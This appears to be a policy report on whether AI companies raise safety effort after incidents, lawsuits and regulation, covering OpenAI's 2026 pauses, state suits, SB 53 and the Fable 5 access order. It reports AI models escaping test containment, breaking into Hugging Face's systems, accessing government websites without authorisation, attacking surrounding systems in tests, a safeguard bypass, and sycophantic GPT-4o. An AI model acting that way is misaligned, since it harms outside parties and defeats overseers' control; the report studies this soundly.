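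METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say what kinds of evidence were missing. A compute audit could work the same way, with the auditor seeing the detailed logs and the public seeing only broad percentages. Those percentages would reveal much less to competitors than the evidence Anthropic redacted, so commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding them.

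## Whether AI companies spend more after incidents

AI companies that keep their safety spending private also don't disclose how it changes after an accident. They announce pauses, new monitors and new rules, but outsiders can't tell from these announcements whether a company has greatly increased its effort or had already planned the work.

### What would count as a response

A company responds to an incident if its safety effort rises soon afterwards in the area that failed and stays higher. For an AI company, "soon" means within weeks or a few months, because a rise a year later could have many other causes. The rise has to last because almost any company works hard on an accident in the week it happens.

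The rise also has to exceed what would have happened anyway. If a company's spending on monitoring was already growing by 5 percent a month, it would be 16 percent higher three months after an incident even if nobody had reacted.

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm should spend more after an accident only if it learns that failures are more likely or more expensive than it thought. If it already knew the risk and budgeted for it, the accident was bad luck and the budget should stay the same. Suppose a firm would bear all of a $100 million loss and estimates a 10 percent chance of failure without safety work. With the constants used earlier, it spends $2.2 million on safety. If an accident leads it to raise that estimate to 50 percent for its next product, it spends $6.1 million.

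### The Hugging Face breach and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When it disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which work could resume.

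Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model is critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the breach.

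On 18 August OpenAI announced its new monitoring system and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

### Why the breach can't take all the credit

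The Astra result came 11 days before the August announcement and would have forced a slowdown even without the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's framework already required the company to hold back a critical model until it had suitable safeguards. The company told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent.

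OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, emphasizes the breach more. According to the post, the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the company's training systems. Neither post gives the date the pause began. If it began before 7 August, the Astra announcement can't have triggered it, though staff may have seen early results.

Some parts of the response are easier to trace to a particular event. The July restrictions followed the breach within days. Axios reported that an OpenAI engineer told a security conference in the first week of August, before the Astra announcement, that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The Astra result, however, led OpenAI to require monitoring of all Astra's tool use.

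The largest change, wider monitoring of training and evaluations, could have come from either event. Before the breach, OpenAI had monitors but didn't run them on the tests involved, and the wider monitoring corrects that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. The breach therefore probably influenced which work OpenAI chose to monitor, even if Astra helped to justify the cost.

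OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards before it disclosed its role in the breach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes another internal model, trained for long tasks, that failed in ways the existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new tests. Some of the August work may have continued this effort.

Staff may have influenced the decision too. Several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause also protected OpenAI's ability to build its next model by helping it keep researchers.

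### The September pause and the November rules

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, another model escaped. It was an internal research model that got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* that the company's "kill switch failed".

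This pause is much easier to attribute to an incident, because it began on the day of the escape. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also links it to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. Those were safety failures too, so the pause was a response to a safety failure under either explanation.

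On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. But the company announced the delay a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, so it also had a political reason to appear careful.

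The rules OpenAI published on 18 November closely match the September failure. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The August rules had given staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was a false alarm, which is a long time if a model is already online.

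OpenAI was still adding controls four months after the breach, which is better evidence of a lasting response than the August announcement alone. It is too early to tell whether the company will keep the November rules when they delay an important release.

### Announcements and resources

OpenAI has described its new safeguards in detail but published few figures on what they cost:

| Change | Published size | Main purpose |
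|---|---|---|
| Investigating the breach | $4–15 million of compute, an outside estimate | Understand the breach |
| August pause | Two weeks | Strengthen containment and monitoring |
| Wider monitoring | Roughly 20% of the compute it covers | Catch unauthorised actions |
| Staff moved to security, safety and alignment | No number | Both repairs and general safety |
| More compute for understanding how models reason | No number | General safety |
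| September pause | 20 September to 1 October | Respond to the escape |
| Outside assessments | Four organisations | General safety |

Experts who spoke to Fortune gave the estimate for the investigation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the extra compute for understanding models.

A pause shows that a company will give something up for safety, but it raises safety effort only if researchers spend the time on work such as testing safeguards. If they work on other products instead, the pause only reduces capability research. OpenAI did some safety work during its two-week pause by attacking its own research systems to find weaknesses. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause affected later ones, according to The Next Web.

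The monitoring figure is a cost per unit of work and doesn't measure how much more work OpenAI now monitors. Before the breach, the company already monitored many of its most important training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. At the same cost per unit, raising the monitored share of its research compute from 50 to 60 percent would increase its monitoring bill by a fifth, while raising it from 10 to 60 percent would make the bill six times as large.

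When a company responds to a breach by moving people into work on keeping models contained, its total safety staff grows only if some of them come from outside safety. Suppose a company with 100 safety staff moves 30 people into containment. It now has 130 safety staff if they come from capability research, but still has 100 if they come from its biology and mental-health safety teams, and in that case the move has made other accidents more likely. OpenAI hasn't said how many people it moved or where they came from.

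### Repairing a fault or doing more safety work

Companies can often show that they have fixed a known fault. OpenAI built a test that imitated the conditions of the breach and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But the September escape, less than three weeks after OpenAI published this result, involved a different model in a different environment. Good results on a test based on an earlier accident therefore offered limited protection against another.

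There are some signs of broader safety work. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, and not only to the behaviours that contributed to the breach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI enforces this requirement, every large run will take staff time, even if nothing has recently gone wrong.

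In November OpenAI also let in four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, which matter especially for Goodfire because OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with it. The assessments cover much more than the faults that led to the breach, but they are only a pilot and would be easy to end.

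OpenAI's safety effort very probably rose after July, at least in containment and monitoring, because it would be hard to extend monitoring to so many training runs without using more compute. It is much less certain that safety's share of the company's resources rose, since spending on capabilities may have grown just as fast.

### What OpenAI's rivals did

Anthropic had its own incidents that summer, when its models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests that had accidentally given them internet access. On 14 August the company published a 186-page risk report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later.

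Anthropic's decision not to pause could mean that it was already better protected. A company that spent more before an accident has less to add afterward, so a small response doesn't prove neglect. Anthropic's incidents also gave it less reason to doubt its containment, because the models used a connection they had received by mistake and didn't have to break out. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to pause, since it would have lost ground to competitors and was preparing to sell shares. Its training delay in November doesn't show which explanation is right, because the company said no incident prompted the delay.

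Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. Meta blamed an outside testing company for setting up the test incorrectly, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). If Meta was right, the obvious fix was to supervise its testers more closely, which would cost far less than monitoring all of its research. A company that investigates its own accident therefore has a financial interest in finding a narrow cause.

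These rivals behaved somewhat like the security chiefs in the IANS survey, few of whom attributed a larger budget to a major breach elsewhere in their industry. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic and Meta had incidents of their own to learn from.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

An earlier case at OpenAI has a simpler explanation. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests it used to approve releases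 measured flattery.

OpenAI promised to add such tests and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when other measurements looked good. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on questions designed to provoke them. The response came quickly, addressed the fault and was still in place for the next major model. There was also no second event like the Astra result that might have prompted it instead.

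The extra spending was probably small. OpenAI had to design the test and decide what counts as flattery, but running a list of questions is among the cheapest kinds of safety work. The commitment to reject updates that users like was more expensive, and outsiders can't see how often OpenAI has done that.

### An incident that changed little

Two weeks before it learned of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI dealt with a serious incident without slowing its research much. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet and exchange messages when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

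On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service at OpenAI. Security staff blocked the weakness they knew about, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, but OpenAI didn't extend its monitoring to the hacking tests that had caused the outage. The tests resumed, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

The managers who handled the July incident didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so it looked to them like an outage with a known cause. A company that bases its safety budget on expected losses can respond only to the losses it recognises. OpenAI has since concluded that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals, and it has written clearer rules on who must be told about a warning and who can stop a test.

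The public knows about this episode only because a much larger accident followed and led OpenAI to investigate and publish its findings. Companies have little reason to publicise a near miss that leads to nothing worse. Incidents that end with a quick repair are the least likely to become public, so the known cases probably overstate how often an incident leads to more safety work.

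## Whether lawsuits and regulation raise AI companies' safety effort

A company can quietly fix a fault that nobody outside has noticed, but this is harder once the family of a user who died has the chat logs and has hired a lawyer. Lawsuits and regulation are both new to AI companies, so most of the evidence about their effects covers only two years.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which could afford to pay large damages and had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

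A federal judge ruled in the spring of 2025 that chatbot apps can count as products under product liability law, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. This helps victims because the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof that it was careless. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies admitted no liability and kept the terms secret, so outsiders can't compare the payments with the harm or with the cost of better safeguards.

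OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Eight of the twelve were in the original request for coordination, and five of those eight were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)).

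In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned the suit's overlap with cases in state courts. The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

Chat logs make some of these harms easier to trace than most AI harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. A saved conversation could show what ChatGPT told her, but not whether she would have stopped taking the medicine anyway.

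It is harder to hold a company liable for harm to people who never used its chatbot. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts accept that argument, companies will have a stronger legal reason to protect their users than the people those users attack.

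### What the companies changed, and when

Several product changes came soon after lawsuits, but other pressures arrived in the same months.

| Date | Legal or official action | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
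| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into chatbots and children | OpenAI launches the parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, and OpenAI expands its mental-health tests |

OpenAI announced its plan for parental controls on the day the Raines sued, and launched them about five weeks later. The company can't have developed the whole plan in a day, but the suit probably influenced the timing. Seven more suits followed in November, too late to have caused any of these changes.

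OpenAI was already testing for self-harm before the lawsuits. In October 2025 it described its measurements for suicide and self-harm as long-standing. It then added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for other mental-health emergencies, and said that more than 170 mental-health experts had helped improve the model's answers. These additions increased its safety effort, but OpenAI had a reason besides the lawsuits to do this work, because it had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o in April.

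Character.AI's ban is even harder to attribute to one cause. It came a year after Garcia sued, when the company also faced other families' lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and the new California law. Nolan notes that the changes may protect the company from further legal action as well as make the product safer.

A ban also doesn't necessarily mean more safety effort. The new age checks cost money, but a company that turns away its youngest users has fewer vulnerable people to protect and may spend less on monitoring. The ban could still prevent more harm than a larger monitoring budget would, though the families' lawyers worried that it could harm teenagers who had become dependent on the chatbots and suddenly lost them.

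### The $17 billion settlement and the states' suits against OpenAI

The largest recent settlement over harm to young users concerned social media rather than AI chatbots. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled families about the risks. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years if a court approves, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That averages at most $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, as reported in the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

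The settlement money goes to the states, so the other terms matter more for safety effort. Meta must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which will take staff or software every day. It must also check users' ages, limit minors to two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more, and admit an independent auditor, who can check whether the work is happening.

Competition affects the terms too. Meta pays only about 70 percent of the full amount unless TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits, Orlando Weekly reports. If they do, Meta's default limit for minors drops to one hour. Orlando Weekly puts the minimum payment at $12.7 billion, while CyberInsider gives $12.1 billion out of $17.1 billion, which fits the 70 percent better. The race models would predict these terms for a company that fears losing users if it alone is careful.

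Two months later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI with many of the same arguments. They mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI rushed releases with too little testing, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June. Private plaintiffs filed five complaints in the same week as the eight states, including one over the death of a 15-year-old whose family Tech Justice Law (2026) represents.

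The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence that the company created a false appearance of safety. A company could respond to such a claim by keeping its promises or by making fewer. If it never says how much compute safety research will get, nobody can sue it for giving less. Deception lawsuits could therefore make companies more secretive about safety spending, even if the suits also make companies more careful.

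### Whether insurers will pay

Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI harms, but not all policies exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

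The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the paper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 2 percent of a settlement the size of Meta's.

Losing insurance should give a rich company more incentive to prevent accidents, because it will have to pay claims itself. A small firm with few assets has much less reason to take more care, and it loses an insurer that might have demanded safeguards.

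### What the new rules require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lets each company choose its own tests and decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

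New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar frameworks from large developers, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built them. Makers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The European Commission has had the power to fine these companies since August 2026.

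| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $201 billion revenue (Meta's in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.0005% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.0005%, then 0.0015% |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3%, or about $6 billion |

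A $1 million fine is enough to make a company publish a document. It could also justify the $600,000 test campaign from the earlier example, but only if the company thought the state was more than 60 percent likely to catch it skipping the tests. The fine would not justify a two-week delay that costs $70 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, so the same delay would be worthwhile if skipping it carried more than a 23 percent chance of that fine.

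The best-known official estimate of compliance costs covers a different part of the AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost. These figures don't apply to a frontier model, which may cost hundreds of times as much and need different tests.

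The EU has since postponed those high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, mainly AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original deadline for most of these uses was August 2026, so a company that prepared for it paid for work that slower competitors could put off for another 16 months. That company may be less eager to prepare early next time.

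### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

Governments can restrict access to a company's models as well as fine it. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer because it could not restrict access to Americans only at short notice.

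The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. At the hypothetical $5 million a day used earlier, 19 days without the model would cost $95 million, or 95 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

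Anthropic's safety effort rose within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists these changes:

- a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests
- a team to watch the main channels for reports of new bypasses around the clock
- staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research

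This is some of the clearest evidence that government action can raise safety effort, because the new classifier addresses the behaviour that prompted the order. But Anthropic gave no total for the extra spending, and its largest known staff increase came before the order, when it moved people from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. It had also already been working with the government on testing for weeks, so some of the later cooperation may have happened without the order.

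The safety benefit is uncertain too. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, blocking the technique in Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use another model, and made the product worse for honest programmers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

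The order may also be a poor incentive because companies can't predict what would prevent another one. Anthropic had already doubled its safeguards staff, and it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. An executive who sees a careful company lose its product for almost three weeks might invest more in safety or might conclude that good relations with officials matter more.

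The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously said that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to cancel the order, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reports doubts about whether existing law allows it.

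Even so, other companies have reason to take the threat seriously. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released new models only to a small group of partners. The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. For a few weeks, the US government had a cruder version of the power drug regulators have to keep a product off the market.

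### More safety work or more paperwork

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds for danger, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June, before the EU could fine anyone, so it covers how companies prepared for the rules but not their behavior under enforcement.

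Some of the new text probably required new work. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Staff have to assess those risks to follow the framework, and SB 53 makes it an offence for the company not to follow it. A company also has to carry out a risk assessment before it can honestly summarise it. Reporting an incident within 15 days requires someone to notice and investigate it. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the institute's index because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers.

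xAI is the best argument that a framework can be mostly paperwork. It updated its framework despite having no visible safety team, and the institute found large gaps in its tests and no procedure that connected a dangerous result to a decision about release. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade. Among the five companies with new or updated frameworks, only Meta's overall grade improved. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, while OpenAI's fell.

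Those grades are reviewers' judgements and don't directly measure effort. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The institute also faulted Mistral for not publishing a framework. EU rules don't always require companies to publish one, so Mistral could have documents that only regulators see.

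The rules may even have weakened some promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to avoid strict commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. But it cited competition as the reason, and OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, before California passed the law.

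The rules have probably led to some extra safety work, mainly in assessing risks and reporting incidents, and to a lot of documentation of work that the leading companies already did. How much of each can't be determined from the frameworks. European organisations said the NIS2 cybersecurity rules drove their investment, even though security's share of their IT budgets barely changed. AI companies' new documents could likewise make the change look larger than it is.

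### A comparison that could settle it

To tell whether California's SB 53 raised safety effort, researchers would need each company's quarterly spending on safety staff, compute and outside testers. The records should begin at least a year before California enacted the law in September 2025, because some companies may have prepared early. They should also separate spending on testing, monitoring and oversight from spending on reports and legal advice, because the law could have increased mostly the latter.

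Researchers could then compare a company's spending on risks that SB 53 covers with its spending on risks it doesn't. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons, but not ordinary fraud. Suppose a company's spending on catastrophic risks rises from $40 million to $60 million after the law, while its spending on other harms rises from $20 million to $24 million. If both would otherwise have grown by 20 percent, spending on catastrophic risks would have reached $48 million without the law, so the law added $12 million.

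But the company may have moved staff from one kind of risk to the other. Suppose similar companies not covered by the law raised their total safety spending by 40 percent over the same period. At that rate, the company's total would have risen from $60 million to $84 million even without the law, and $84 million is what it spent. The law would then have moved $4 million from fraud and other everyday harms to catastrophic risks without increasing total safety spending. A good study therefore needs to compare spending both between risks and between companies.

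The second is difficult because there are few AI companies, and those with less than $500 million in revenue differ from OpenAI in many other ways. The Fable 5 order and OpenAI's summer accidents also happened during SB 53's first year. Quarterly spending figures would help separate the law's effect from theirs, since a rise that began in January could not be a response to a breach in July. To check whether more spending meant safer products, outside testers could run the same secret set of tests on each company's models before and after the law took effect.

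The EU's postponement offers another test, with many more companies. Makers of hiring software expected to have to meet the high-risk duties in August 2026, until the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. If they then cut their planned testing while similar companies outside the EU market did not, the deadline was the reason for at least some of that testing.
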